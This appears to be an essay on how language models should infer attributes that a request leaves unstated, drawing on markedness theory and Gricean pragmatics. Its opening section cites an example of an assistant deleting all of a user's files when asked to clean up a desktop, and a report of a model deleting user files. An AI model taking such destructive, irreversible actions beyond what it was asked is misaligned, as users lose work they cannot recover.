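# How language models should infer the unstated attributes of an underspecified request

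## What a request leaves unsaid

An underspecified request is clearly worded but leaves at least one relevant attribute of the result unstated. Most requests are underspecified. Someone who asks a friend to bring back a newspaper doesn't say that it should be today's, but the friend brings today's anyway. People fill such gaps so easily that they seldom notice. Language models have to fill them too, and how they should do so is a question for linguistics and logic as much as for engineering.

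A request for "a picture of a doctor" leaves out the doctor's sex, age, skin colour, medical specialty, country and decade, and whether the picture should be a photograph or a drawing. A doctor in a swimming costume would be a wrong guess for most purposes. It is harder to say what would count as a wrong guess about sex, since a picture of a woman and a picture of a man both fit the request. If a system draws a man every time, no single picture is a mistake, but many people would say that the system has got something wrong.

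"A picture of the founding fathers" doesn't specify sex, skin colour or century either. But the phrase refers to particular men, the politicians who led the American Revolution and framed the US Constitution, so all three are known from the historical record. Showing a founding father as Black, as a woman or in a modern suit is an error. Google's Gemini image generator became notorious in 2024 for mistakes of this kind. The artist still has to choose which of the men to show, and whether they are arguing or posing.

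In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. OpenAI classes this as misunderstanding the task. The user has not said what a clean desktop looks like, which files still matter, or whether anything may be permanently deleted. A wrong guess is also more harmful here than in a request for a picture, because a user can ask for another picture in seconds but may never recover a deleted thesis. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* describes a handful of similar losses, although a mistake with a directory variable caused them, not a misread request.

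Carelessness explains only some of these gaps. *QuestBench* (2025), which tests whether models can ask for a missing fact, points out that users may not know what information the model lacks. Even careful users cannot fully specify a picture. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) observe in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that any description of reasonable length must omit most of what a realistic scene contains, such as where the light comes from, what the carpet is made of, and how high the viewer's eye is.

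### Attributes, values and usual values

An attribute is a way in which results can differ, such as sex, period or price, and a value is a specific choice for that attribute. Builders of database assistants treat the attribute as a slot and the value as what fills it. If a query should name a city but doesn't, *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026), a collection of incomplete questions about tables, gives it a three-part label consisting of an empty string, "City" and "Missing".

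Without the word "relevant" in the definition, every request would count as underspecified. In *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity*, Poesio takes an example from the linguists Zwicky and Sadock. "My sister is the Ruritanian secretary of state" leaves open whether the sister is older or younger than the speaker, and whether she holds the post by birth or by merit. Almost every sentence leaves out details like these, which don't affect whether it is true. Poesio reserves "underspecified" for sentences whose truth can depend on how one fills in the facts. Requests are neither true nor false, but we can draw a similar distinction by calling an attribute relevant if some value of it would make the result worse for the person who asked. By this definition, the number of buttons on the doctor's coat is almost never relevant.

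The usual value of an unmentioned attribute is the one most hearers would assume. For example, Hutchinson and colleagues note that people in pictures usually wear clothes, even if the description doesn't mention clothing. Usual values depend on the setting as well as the words. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), a diner who orders filet mignon without mentioning cooking will complain if the waiter brings it raw, but a customer who places the same order at a butcher's expects it raw.

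Unstated attributes also depend on one another. "A man counting money in a car", another of Hutchinson and colleagues' examples, doesn't specify a country, but the banknotes, the licence plate design and the side the steering wheel is on all depend on one. A system that chooses Japan has settled all three, and a picture that mixes Japanese plates with dollar bills would need an explanation.

### Underspecified, ambiguous, vague

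Philosophers and linguists use "ambiguous" more narrowly than in everyday speech, where it describes any unclear remark. For them, an ambiguous expression has two or more distinct meanings, as "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A vague expression, such as "bald", has one meaning with a blurred boundary. Some men are bald, some are not, and for some there is no clear answer. An unspecific expression has one clear meaning that covers several kinds of case. "Aunt" covers a mother's sister and a father's sister, and English speakers can understand the word without knowing which is meant.

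One can tell them apart by asking whether the word would clearly apply to a thing if every fact about it were known. "Aunt" either applies or doesn't, whichever side of the family she is on. With "bald", one can know the exact number of hairs and still hesitate. With "bat", the answer depends on which meaning the speaker had in mind. When the facts don't settle the question, the linguist Manfred Pinkal, whose theory Poesio sets out, calls the expression ambiguous if people perceive a few separate ways of making it precise, and vague if they perceive a continuum.

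The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a second check for ambiguity, which it calls a contradiction test. "That bank isn't a bank" is awkward but can be true of a riverside, so "bank" is ambiguous, whereas "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" cannot be true of anyone. "She's a doctor, but she isn't a doctor" makes sense about a historian with a PhD, so "doctor" is ambiguous between a physician and the holder of a doctorate. But nobody could use that sentence to say that a physician is a woman, so the doctor's sex is a gap and not a second meaning. "Desktop" is ambiguous between the screen and the machine, though probably only a technician who cleans hardware would take "clean up my desktop" to mean the machine. The test works poorly for words like "dog", which can mean the species or only its males, because one meaning contains the other.

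*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a query as underspecified when the query and the available context are not enough to identify the actions the user intends. Unlike ambiguity, which is a property of the words alone, underspecification therefore also depends on context. For example, "Clean up my desktop" is fully or almost fully specified if the user said a minute earlier that everything older than a month belongs in the archive folder.

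Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define underspecification formally in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*. They describe a problem as a set of variables, constraints C that link them, an assignment A of the values known so far, and a target variable Y that the model must determine. Let Ω be the set of all complete assignments consistent with both C and A. The problem is underspecified if Y takes more than one value within Ω. Its degree of underspecification, k, is the size of the smallest set of further variables whose values, whatever they turn out to be, would fix Y. In a guessing game where the hidden animal can swim and the remaining candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle, k is 3 because the player may need to know about gills, eggs and feathers. One answer can still be enough, since an animal with gills must be the shark.

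This formalism works well when one right answer exists and somebody knows it. The desktop request fits that description fairly well, but the doctor request fits it badly, because the person asking for the picture may have no particular doctor in mind for further questions to uncover. The formalism also treats everything left in Ω alike. If the request is for a parrot, a live bird and a stuffed one both satisfy the constraints, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the live one, so the usual values have to come from somewhere else.

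### Kinds of underspecified question

The most careful recent classification deals with questions. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, distinguish four types, with examples from existing collections:

- Missing components. "What's the capital?" needs a country or region.
- Undetermined words or references. In a question about when the Giants last reached the playoffs, "the Giants" may be the football team or the baseball team.
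- Undetermined perspective or granularity. The First World War broke out at one moment politically and at another militarily.
- Undetermined standard or preference. A request for the best smartwatches of 2023 does not say what "best" consists in.

One question can belong to several types. The one in the paper's title leaves open which championship, what "richest" means and in which year.

"Underspecified" is an umbrella term in this classification. The Giants are a plain case of ambiguity, and the paper itself relates "best" to vagueness. The missing country is underspecification in the narrow sense. The outbreak of the war probably is too, since Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle distinguish it from vagueness because the competing perspectives are definite and generally acknowledged. The doctor's sex doesn't fit comfortably into any of the four categories. "Capital" requires a country, and the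 question has no answer until one is supplied. The word "doctor" doesn't require a sex in this way, but the picture does.

*LHAW* (2026) offers a more natural division for tasks such as tidying the desktop. Drawing on 33 tasks that agents carry out over many steps, it sorts the missing information that made agents fail or diverge into four kinds: goal, constraint, input and context. For the desktop, these might be what tidy looks like, what the assistant must not delete, which files are in scope, and why the user wants it done today.

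Even the questions researchers use as tests are often underspecified. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle used a language model to sort 3,824 questions from four standard test sets, and it marked between 15.9% and 53.4% of each set as underspecified. These shares are rough, since the model's labels matched the hand-checked ones on only 77% of a sample of 150 questions. Some of the questions it marked are confused rather than underspecified. One asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride", but these are two different pieces, by Mendelssohn and Wagner, so added context can't fix the question. When another model rewrote the underspecified questions from one set to fill in the missing details, GPT-4o's score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. The rewriting model had access to the reference answers, so this result is an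 upper limit on what clearer questions could achieve.

Questions about images are often underspecified too. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) reports an audit in which 59% of the questions in one collection and 47% in another were missing qualifiers. A typical question, "How big can this plant become?", doesn't specify whether "big" means height or diameter, and a model that picks the unintended one is marked wrong.

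### What the model has to go on

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, so that it can continue any passage, and then on conversations, so that it follows instructions and writes only the assistant's part. According to OpenAI, the assistant receives a request in a list of messages that can also include instructions from the company and the application's developer, the user's earlier messages, the assistant's own replies and the output of tools such as a web search. The standing instructions that come before the user's first message are commonly called the system prompt. A request for "a picture of a doctor" may therefore arrive in an application for a children's hospital, or after a long exchange about Victorian surgery. Anything in the request or its surroundings that bears on an unstated attribute is a contextual cue. Cues can be lost when a conversation grows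 longer than the model can process, because ChatGPT then drops part of it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material.

When a request gives no cues about an attribute, the model's training determines it. Hutchinson and colleagues expect a model with an underspecified prompt to fall back on correlations in its training data. Image products may also use a language model to rewrite the prompt, adding detail before an image is generated. This step may give the doctor a sex and a nationality without the user seeing it.

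### Three kinds of gap and four responses

Unstated attributes can be fixed, presumed, or open, depending on what, if anything, determines them. A fixed attribute is determined by the thing named or its setting, like the sex of the founding fathers. A presumed attribute has a conventional value that holds unless there is evidence against it. For example, a parrot in a picture is presumed to be alive unless something suggests a museum case. An open attribute is one that neither the request nor any shared convention determines. These categories apply to individual attributes rather than whole requests, and a single request usually leaves more than one kind unstated.

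| Request | Fixed | Presumed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picture of a doctor | an adult | alive, clothed, of the present day | sex, skin colour, specialty |
| A picture of the founding fathers | sex, skin colour, century | shown as statesmen, not as boys | which of them, how many |
| Clean up my desktop | whose desktop it is | files the user needs survive | folders by date or by project |

Some of these placements are disputable. For example, someone who thinks the make-up of the medical profession gives the doctor's sex a usual value would move it one column to the left.

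When a request leaves an attribute unspecified, a model can do four things. It can assume a value without saying so. It can vary the value across several results, such as by showing many different people when asked for a picture of a boss, which Hutchinson and colleagues call "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out". It can state its assumption so that the user can correct it, or it can ask before doing anything. Hutchinson and colleagues also describe leaving the attribute ambiguous in the image by showing a stick figure or a person facing away, but few people who ask for a picture of a doctor want one facing away.

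An assistant can combine these responses to an underspecified request. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business trip to London booked, with a hotel near Canary Wharf. The recommended reply assumes non-stop flights, sets out a budget of $4,000 and asks for approval before spending any of it. Varying the unstated details works better for pictures than for actions, because an assistant can draw four different doctors but can tidy a desktop only once. It could still propose several plans for tidying it.

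Researchers do not always use these names in the same way. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out research for a user, sorts their behaviour into "Unaware", "Assume" and "Ask". "Assume" covers only assumptions that the agent states, so an agent that fills a gap silently counts as "Unaware", the most frequent category for every agent in the study. That label is probably fair when the missing detail is a date range. But applied to pictures, it would also cover a system that draws a doctor wearing clothes without mentioning that assumption.

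## Marked and unmarked terms

The wording of a request can be a clue to attributes it leaves unstated. Someone who asks for a picture of a lioness has specified the animal's sex, while someone who asks for a picture of a lion may have meant a male or may not have thought about it. Linguists call "lioness" the marked term, because it signals a special value, and "lion", the plain form, the unmarked term.

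### From speech sounds to meanings

The idea comes from Nikolai Trubetzkoy, a Russian linguist of the Prague School, who in the 1930s studied pairs of speech sounds in which one has a feature that the other lacks. Either sound in the pair "d" and "t" could count as the marked one, because the vocal cords vibrate only for "d", but speakers usually pronounce "t" with more tension. To decide between them, Trubetzkoy looked at positions where the contrast disappears, which linguists call neutralisation. German speakers pronounce "Rad" (wheel) and "Rat" (advice) identically, with a "t" at the end. Because "t" is the sound that remains, it is the unmarked one in German, though in another language it could be "d".

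In 1932 Trubetzkoy's colleague Roman Jakobson extended the idea to grammar and vocabulary. In one of his examples, the Russian word "oslitsa" means a female donkey, while "osël" doesn't specify sex, so speakers can use it for a male or for donkeys in general. Haspelmath (2006), in *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)*, describes this as a contrast between a term that specifies A and one that is indifferent between A and non-A. Jakobson found the same pattern in Russian verbs, where the perfective form presents an event as complete and the imperfective leaves open whether it is.

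### The two readings of an unmarked term

Jakobson also observed that an unmarked term can either give no information about the feature (its neutral reading) or signal that the feature is absent (its contrasting reading).

"Dog" can mean a dog of either sex or only a male, while "bitch" means only a female. A "No dogs" sign applies to bitches too, but if a breeder asks whether a puppy is a dog or a bitch, the answer "a dog" means that it is male. The linguist John Lyons pointed out that English speakers can say "male dog" and "female dog", but "male bitch" is a contradiction and "female bitch" is redundant.

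The singular can similarly leave number irrelevant, as in "The cow is a domestic animal" (an example from Bybee in *Markedness*), or mean just one, as in "The cow is in the garden".

A language model faces the same choice between readings whenever a request omits an attribute, and the wording of the request doesn't show which reading is right. In the request for a parrot, leaving out "stuffed" has the contrasting reading, because the user almost certainly means a live bird. Leaving out "female" has the neutral reading, since it would be silly to conclude that the parrot must be male. The model should presume the opposite of the omitted term when the reading is contrasting, and leave the attribute open when there is only a neutral reading, unless something else settles it.

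In Jakobson's example, someone asks whether an animal is an "oslitsa" and hears "No, an osël", which can only mean a male. Setting the two terms against each other seems to produce this contrasting reading, but Haspelmath points out that contrast isn't enough. Nobody can sensibly answer "Is that a bus?" with "No, a vehicle". "Vehicle" is the more general term, just as "osël" is, but it never comes to mean a vehicle other than a bus.

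Haspelmath compares nine pairs of words to see how far the plain term can cover the other one. The answers for six of them, on three of the tests, are as follows:

| Plain term, other term | "I saw a lion", about a lioness | "I'm looking for a lion", where a lioness would do | "Lions", for a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle, bus | yes | yes | yes |
| lion, lioness | yes | yes | yes |
| cow, bull | doubtful | doubtful | yes |
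| Arzt, Ärztin (German: physician, female physician) | no | yes | yes |
| man, woman | no | no | only in general statements |
| king, queen | no | no | no |

These judgements rest on the intuitions of a few linguists, and Haspelmath warns that English speakers vary a good deal. Still, the middle test is practically a request. A German speaker who says "I saw an Arzt" conveys that the doctor was a man, but a speaker who is looking for an Arzt will accept a woman. The word has a narrower reading in a report than in a request, and a model that applied the narrower reading to requests would too readily assume a man.

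A request for a picture of an Arzt is harder to classify. The user has no particular doctor in mind, which favours the broad reading. But the picture will show a particular doctor, and many German speakers would call a woman in it an Ärztin. The broad reading is probably the better guess, though the table doesn't establish this.

### Greenberg's criteria

Joseph Greenberg's *Language Universals* (1966) gave linguists a way to check markedness across many languages. He listed several signs of an unmarked term, three of which matter most here.

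- Frequency. The unmarked term occurs more often in texts. Greenberg counted nouns in Sanskrit, Latin, Russian and French, and found about three singulars for every plural.
- Simpler form. The unmarked term has no more parts than the marked one, and often fewer. English speakers add "-s" to "car" for the plural and "-ess" to "lion" for the female.
- Neutralisation. The unmarked term appears where the contrast is suspended. After a number, Turkish speakers use the singular, as if one said "three book" in English.

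Greenberg also noted that some languages have an optional marker. Korean speakers can add "-tul" to a noun to make it plural, but the bare word "chayk" can refer to one book or several. People are usually talking about one book, so according to Haspelmath, hearers assume there is one and revise that assumption if they need to. The singular here behaves like a presumed attribute without being part of what "chayk" means.

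The criteria don't always apply together. "Old" and "young" are equally simple in form, but "old" is the unmarked term. People ask how old a baby is without suggesting that the baby is old, whereas "How young is she?" presupposes that she is young. "Long", "high" and "deep" are unmarked in the same way. Bybee reports an explanation from the psychologists Clark and Clark, who say that having length is more basic than lacking it because a line is still a line as it gets longer but eventually vanishes if it keeps getting shorter.

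The unmarked adjectives are also more frequent. In English, "long" occurs 392 times per million words and "short" 198 times, while "deep" is more than six times as frequent as "shallow". "Long" and "deep" are also used in neutral questions, but Haspelmath argues that such questions are far too rare to account for differences this large.

The distinction between marked and unmarked terms matters for the questions an assistant asks as well as the requests it receives. "How cheap should the hotel be?" presupposes that the user wants a cheap one, while "How much would you like to spend?" doesn't.

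### How markedness reverses

In professions that men have dominated, the longer term usually refers to a woman, as in "priest" and "priestess". But because most nurses have been women, English speakers say "nurse" and "male nurse". The sex that speakers leave unstated therefore depends on the profession, and "male is unmarked" would be a bad general rule for a model.

The plural can also be the unmarked form. The Welsh word for feathers is "plu", and a single feather is the longer "pluen". Some Frisian nouns have had different stems in the singular and plural, and speakers have been making the stems match. Bybee notes that they usually keep the singular stem, but keep the plural one for things that come in pairs or groups, such as horns, stairs, tears and geese. People encounter and mention these things several at a time, so the plural is the ordinary case.

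The usual reading of a word can also change within a community. Several Mayan languages of Chiapas, Mexico, had a word for deer, "čih". When Europeans brought sheep, speakers called them "cotton deer". As sheep became more important, people dropped "cotton", and "čih" alone came to mean sheep. Tzotzil speakers can now add a word meaning "wild" when they mean a deer, and speakers of one variety of Tzeltal have to, because "čih" alone can no longer refer to deer there.

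"America" has had a similar history in English. It once referred to the whole landmass, though speakers mostly used it for the part the English had settled. Today it means the United States, so "I'm from America, more specifically from South America" sounds wrong. The usual reading, which a speaker could once override, has become part of the word's meaning.

Languages also differ in how much they mark. Diessel compares four in *Markedness*. English and Tartar mark only the plural. Zulu has a prefix for each number, "umu-ntu" for a person and "aba-ntu" for people, and Mlabri, a language of Southeast Asia, uses the same form for singular and plural. When they don't know someone's sex, speakers of some languages use the masculine, but speakers of Jarawara, in the Amazon, use the feminine. A model that learned its defaults from English may therefore misread a request in another language, even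 if it translates every word correctly.

Communities also differ in what they leave unmarked. In Maidu, a Native American language of California, "majdy" means a human being. Maidu hearers would ordinarily take it to mean a Maidu person, and speakers added a word for anyone else, as in "wolem majdy" for a white person. Social scientists have since extended markedness to social groups more generally.

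Some defaults come from policy rather than frequency. Wurzel, in *On Markedness*, quotes a 1930 letter from Jakobson to Trubetzkoy about the Soviet secret police, who assumed that everyone belonged to the anti-Bolshevik White Guard unless someone proved otherwise. Jakobson remarked that loyalty to the Soviets was the marked case in that setting. The police had not based this default on a count showing that most people were enemies. The operator of an application can also set a default by policy.

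Examples like these suggest that a term isn't permanently marked or unmarked. Jensen (2012), in *Markedness, participation and grammatical paradigms*, argues from Danish grammar that markedness depends on the contexts in which speakers use the forms as well as on the forms themselves. For a model, this means that the conversation history matters. On a page about an all-male nursing order, for example, "nurse" no longer suggests a woman.

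### Haspelmath's objection

Haspelmath thinks linguists should stop using the word "markedness". It has at least twelve senses, which he sorts into four groups: complexity, difficulty, abnormality, and a correlation among several of these properties. Linguists have called a term marked because it has a more specific meaning, has an extra ending, is rare in texts, refers to something rare in the world, is hard to pronounce, or is found in few languages. He says many of them don't realise that others use the word differently.

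These properties don't always go together. "Mare" and "female hippo" are equally specific, since each names a species and a sex, but "female hippo" is longer and rarer. Bybee credits this example to the linguist John Haiman. If someone calls "female hippo" marked, the reader can't tell whether they are describing its meaning, its length or its rarity.

Haspelmath also argues that markedness explains nothing. He attributes the patterns to frequency, because people use shorter expressions for what they mention often. English speakers say "egg" for a hen's egg but "ostrich egg" for an ostrich's. The same principle predicts "male nurse" and the Welsh words for feathers, which are exceptions for any theory that treats the singular or the masculine as inherently unmarked. He recommends replacing "marked" with plainer terms, such as "rare" or, for a term with an extra ending, "overtly coded", and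 describing the meaning properly where meaning is at issue. His later paper, *Explaining grammatical coding asymmetries*, develops the account in terms of frequency and predictability.

Other linguists have accepted part of this criticism. Bybee agrees that a term meaning little more than "unusual" has lost its scientific value, but maintains that the patterns Jakobson and Greenberg found are real and need explaining. Bybee thinks that no single cause covers them all and that the explanation has to combine frequency, meaning and the history of the forms. Miestamo (2007), in *Symmetric and asymmetric encoding of functional domains, with remarks on typological markedness*, accepts the warning against overuse but still discusses markedness when comparing languages. Jensen defends the concept more strongly, arguing that the early theory is still useful for describing the grammar of a particular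 language.

Haspelmath's case against markedness as an explanation is strong, but it is weaker against Jakobson's observation about the two readings, because that observation describes what speakers do, whatever the cause. Haspelmath needs much the same distinction for "lion" and "lioness", although he would describe it in terms of what the word means and what hearers infer from it.

### Which of these notions matter for requests

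Specificity of meaning matters most. Lehmann (1989) writes in *Markedness and grammaticalization* that a marked sign contains a bit of meaning that its partner lacks. If the user writes "lioness", the model doesn't need to infer the animal's sex because the word specifies it, whereas "lion" leaves the sex open.

Frequency is evidence of what hearers expect, but frequency in texts is easy to confuse with frequency in the world. Haspelmath observes that there are many more beetles than dogs, but people mention dogs more often. They also talk about eating much more than about going to the bathroom, though they presumably do both about equally often. A language model learns from what people write about, and how often they write about something may be a poor guide to how common it is and a worse one to what a particular user wants.

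An extra word or ending often shows which value people treat as special, as in "male nurse", but pairs like "dog" and "bitch" or "old" and "young" have no such sign. The linguist Laurence Horn took up the separate question of whether a hearer should read something into an unusually long way of saying an ordinary thing. Difficulty of pronunciation and rarity across languages have no bearing on requests.

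One practical check is how often people mention each value of an attribute. They say "stuffed parrot" when the bird is stuffed, but seldom say "live parrot" unless someone might think otherwise. This suggests that "parrot" on its own usually means a live one. "Cheap hotel" and "expensive hotel" are both ordinary phrases, so "hotel" on its own leaves the price open.

The check works because an omission is informative only if people would normally have mentioned the alternative. Bybee describes how this arose in grammar. In a language with no plural ending, a bare noun can refer to any number of things, but once speakers always add an ending when they mean several, hearers infer that a bare noun means one. Requests are much less regular than grammar. Nearly everyone who wants a stuffed parrot will say so, but someone who would prefer a male nurse in a picture might easily not think to mention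 it.

Markedness can show that an expression has a usual reading in some community, but not whether a particular speaker is relying on it. The phrase "male nurse" is good evidence that English speakers tend to think of nurses as women, but poor evidence that someone who asks for a picture of a nurse wants a woman in it. A breeder who writes "I'm looking for a dog for my bitch" is using "dog" in contrast to "bitch" and needs a male, but a child who wants a dog for Christmas probably isn't using the word that way.

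## What a hearer may infer from silence

A breeder who asks for a dog to mate with a bitch doesn't say that it must be male, because the listener can work that out from the purpose. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) used the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys in this way without saying it, and described the reasoning hearers use to work it out.

### Grice's maxims

Grice, a philosopher of language, observed that conversation is usually a joint effort. People expect one another to contribute whatever the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle, and sorted the more specific expectations, or maxims, into four groups:

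- Quantity. Give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality. Don't say what you believe is false or what you have no good evidence for.
- Relation. Be relevant.
- Manner. Be clear, brief and orderly.

In one of his examples, a motorist beside a stranded car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open. The motorist can still work it out:

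1. He has told me that there is a garage round the corner.
2. I have no reason to think he is being uncooperative, so his reply should help me to get petrol.
3. A garage that is closed or has no petrol wouldn't help me, so he must think that this one is, or at least may be, open and selling petrol.
4. He knows that I can see this, and he has done nothing to stop me from thinking it.
5. So he has implicated that the garage is open and has petrol.

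The motorist infers an unstated attribute, that the garage is open, from the purpose of the exchange. The word "garage" doesn't imply this, since a closed garage is still a garage. The passer-by could add "but it may have shut by now" without contradicting himself. Grice held that speakers can cancel any conversational implicature in this way.

A hearer can sometimes infer what a speaker means from what the speaker leaves out. A lecturer writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. The lecturer knows the pupil's work and knows that the reader wants to hear about it, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. But when someone planning a trip asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France", they naturally conclude that the speaker doesn't know the town. Both speakers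 give less information than the hearer needs, but the hearer explains the gap differently because the lecturer could easily have said more.

A speaker may also leave a detail out of a request because they don't care about it. Grice wrote his maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, and acknowledged that they would have to be widened to cover talk that directs what others do. He compared conversation with practical help, in which someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to pass four, not two or six. But if brass or steel screws would work equally well, the person mending the car has no reason to mention the metal, and the helper shouldn't infer anything from the omission.

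### Levinson's three heuristics

Some implicatures depend on the particular occasion, like the one about the garage. Others normally come with a form of words, and Grice called these generalised. The linguist Stephen Levinson built a theory of the generalised kind on three rules of thumb, or heuristics, that speakers and hearers share. Nancy Green, in a review of *Presumptive Meanings*, his book of 2000, gives his examples, which are about coloured blocks:

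- Omission. If the speaker didn't say it, it isn't so. "There's a blue pyramid on the red cube" suggests that there isn't a cone on the cube, or a red pyramid.
- Stereotype. If the speaker describes something simply, it is the stereotypical case. The pyramid has the usual shape and sits directly on the cube.
- Odd wording. If the speaker describes something in an unusual way, it isn't normal. "The blue cuboid block is supported by the red cube" suggests that the block isn't quite a cube, or that it is balanced precariously.

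The omission and stereotype heuristics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same attribute. Suppose a user asks for a hotel with a pool and a gym, and doesn't mention breakfast. The omission heuristic implies that the user doesn't need breakfast, because they would otherwise have listed it, while the stereotype heuristic implies that they expect it, because hotels usually serve it.

Grice noticed that when a speaker uses the word "a" and leaves unstated whose person or thing is meant, what hearers infer about that attribute varies with the sentence. "He is meeting a woman this evening" suggests that she isn't his wife, mother or sister. "I broke a finger yesterday" suggests that the finger was the speaker's own. "I have been sitting in a car all morning" suggests nothing about who owns the car.

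When the heuristics conflict, Levinson ranks omission first, then odd wording, then stereotype. This ranking doesn't settle the hotel example, because the omission heuristic only works when there is an obvious set of alternatives, such as cones, pyramids and cubes. The assistant still has to decide whether breakfast was one of the things the user was choosing among. Leaving out breakfast is informative if the user was listing everything that mattered, but not if they were listing only the extras that some hotels lack.

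Grice thought that hearers expect a speaker to be specific when the missing detail would answer many of the further questions they might have. People normally say whose roof has a hole in it, because a hole in my own roof has very different consequences for me from a hole in someone else's. Similarly, a hearer told that a man is spending the evening with "a woman" assumes that the speaker would have said "his wife" if possible, because an evening with one's wife differs from an evening with another woman.

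### Horn's division of labour

Horn, in *Economy and Redundancy in a Dualistic Model of Natural Language*, sets the maxim of Quality aside and reduces the others to two principles that limit each other. The Q principle is that speakers should say as much as they can, which protects the hearer. The R principle is that they should say no more than they must, which saves them effort. A hearer who relies on the Q principle takes "some men" to mean "not all men", because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". A hearer who relies on the R principle fills in what the speaker didn't bother to say.

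Horn uses the two principles to explain how people choose between a short, familiar expression and a longer one that could mean the same. They use the short one for the ordinary case, and the longer one comes to mean the remaining cases. He calls this the division of pragmatic labour. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests an ordinary killing, while "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests something less direct. "Pale red" suggests a shade that isn't pink. A person who "went to church" attended a service, but one who "went to the church" may have been there to repair the roof.

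A longer expression doesn't always mean that something is unusual. Horn found a newspaper report about a training course for diplomats' spouses that mentioned "four other male spouses". A male spouse is simply a husband, and the writer chose the longer phrase because the article was about spouses, most of whom were women.

Levinson doubts that one principle covers both "some" and "caused to die". "All" is more informative than "some", whereas "killed" differs from "caused to die" mainly in being shorter. Horn concedes that the question is real but keeps his two principles.

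In more recent work, Horn discusses pairs such as "finger" and "thumb", "rectangle" and "square", and "vegetarian" and "vegan". The second term in each pair is marked, so the first can have either of Jakobson's readings, neutral or contrasting. "I'm a vegetarian" suggests that the speaker isn't a vegan, because a vegan would have said so. But someone who orders a vegetarian meal will usually accept a vegan one. Requests don't always work this way. Someone who asks for a drawing of a rectangle would probably be surprised to get a square.

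### Why a request for a parrot means a live one

In *Normal State Implicature*, the computer scientist Nancy Green (1990) imagines a customer in a pet shop who says "I'd like to see a parrot". The clerk understands that the customer wants to see a live one, although a dead parrot is also a parrot. In a china shop, the same words would be a request for a porcelain parrot, and a taxidermist who said them might want a dead one. "I'd like some coffee" can mean beans on a coffee farm, a jar of instant in a grocery shop and a hot drink in a restaurant.

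According to Green, someone who asks for a thing implicates that it should be in a particular state if speaker and hearer both believe that:

- the speaker has a plan in which the thing plays a part,
- the plan will succeed only if the thing is in that state,
- the state is the normal one for such a thing in such a plan, and
- making the request is a step in the plan.

The customer can cancel the implicature by adding "a dead one". They can also add "a live one" without sounding redundant if the clerk might have misunderstood. Mentioning a different state blocks the inference too. If a restaurant customer is obviously about to make tea, "a pot of water" means boiling water, but "a pot of warm water" doesn't.

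Green distinguishes a thing's normal state from its stereotype. The stereotypical parrot may be large, green and talkative, but a customer who asks for a parrot hasn't asked for a large, green, talking bird. The two also differ in what the clerk may infer when a request departs from them. If the customer asks for a parrot weighing 100 pounds, the clerk may wonder whether they know anything about parrots, whereas if they ask for a dead one, the clerk may wonder what they want it for.

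Green's conditions are a better guide to requests than Levinson's stereotype heuristic, because they depend on what the person needs rather than on what comes to mind first. Under the heuristic, a request for a picture of a nurse would be a request for a woman. Under Green's conditions, the request doesn't usually implicate a woman, because a male nurse would work equally well on a poster about hand-washing and for most other uses of such a picture. A request for a picture of a parrot for a child's bedroom wall does implicate a live bird, because a dead one would spoil the picture.

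They are also harder to apply. Green leaves open how the hearer recognises the speaker's plan, and how anyone could list everything the plan depends on. A restaurant customer expects the coffee to be safe to drink as well as hot, and to meet countless other conditions that nobody would think to mention.

### Default or worked out in context?

Levinson thinks that hearers supply many of these meanings by default. The meanings attach to a type of expression, and hearers can add them after a word or a phrase, before the speaker finishes the sentence. If a meaning doesn't fit the rest of the sentence or the situation, the hearer drops it. Relevance theorists, including Dan Sperber, Deirdre Wilson and Robyn Carston, reject such defaults and hold that hearers work out all of these meanings from the context, including the ones that seem automatic.

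The main evidence for defaults is how regular some of these inferences are. Most people who hear that Tom finished a paper and went skating assume that he finished the paper first, whoever Tom is and whoever is speaking. *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Horn's distinction between implicatures that need a special context to arise and those that arise unless a special context prevents them.

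Levinson's opponents can reply that a hearer who added meanings word by word would often have to remove them later, so waiting for the whole sentence would be easier. Green's parrot example also counts against defaults attached to words alone, because the same sentence conveys different things in a pet shop and a china shop.

Cancellation is consistent with both views. When context rules out the usual meaning, the hearer reaches the same interpretation whether they added that meaning and then removed it or never added it. Measuring how long people take to understand a sentence could help decide between the views, but only if default meanings have to be faster, which some theorists deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the experiments leave some room for conventional meanings and for automatic ones that depend on context, but suggest that hearers reason more than researchers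 first assumed.

The philosopher François Recanati takes a position in between. He compares understanding an utterance to perceiving an object. Hearers use the context automatically and stop to think only when something seems wrong. This fits the parrot example well, because the clerk knows that this is a pet shop but doesn't consciously rule out dead parrots.

For a language model, the practical difference between the two views is small in ordinary cases, since both predict that a customer in a pet shop wants a live parrot. The difference matters more when the setting is unusual. At a taxidermist's, a model that had attached "live" to "parrot" would need a reason to override that default, whereas a model that started from the customer's purpose would not.

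### Silence in descriptions and requests

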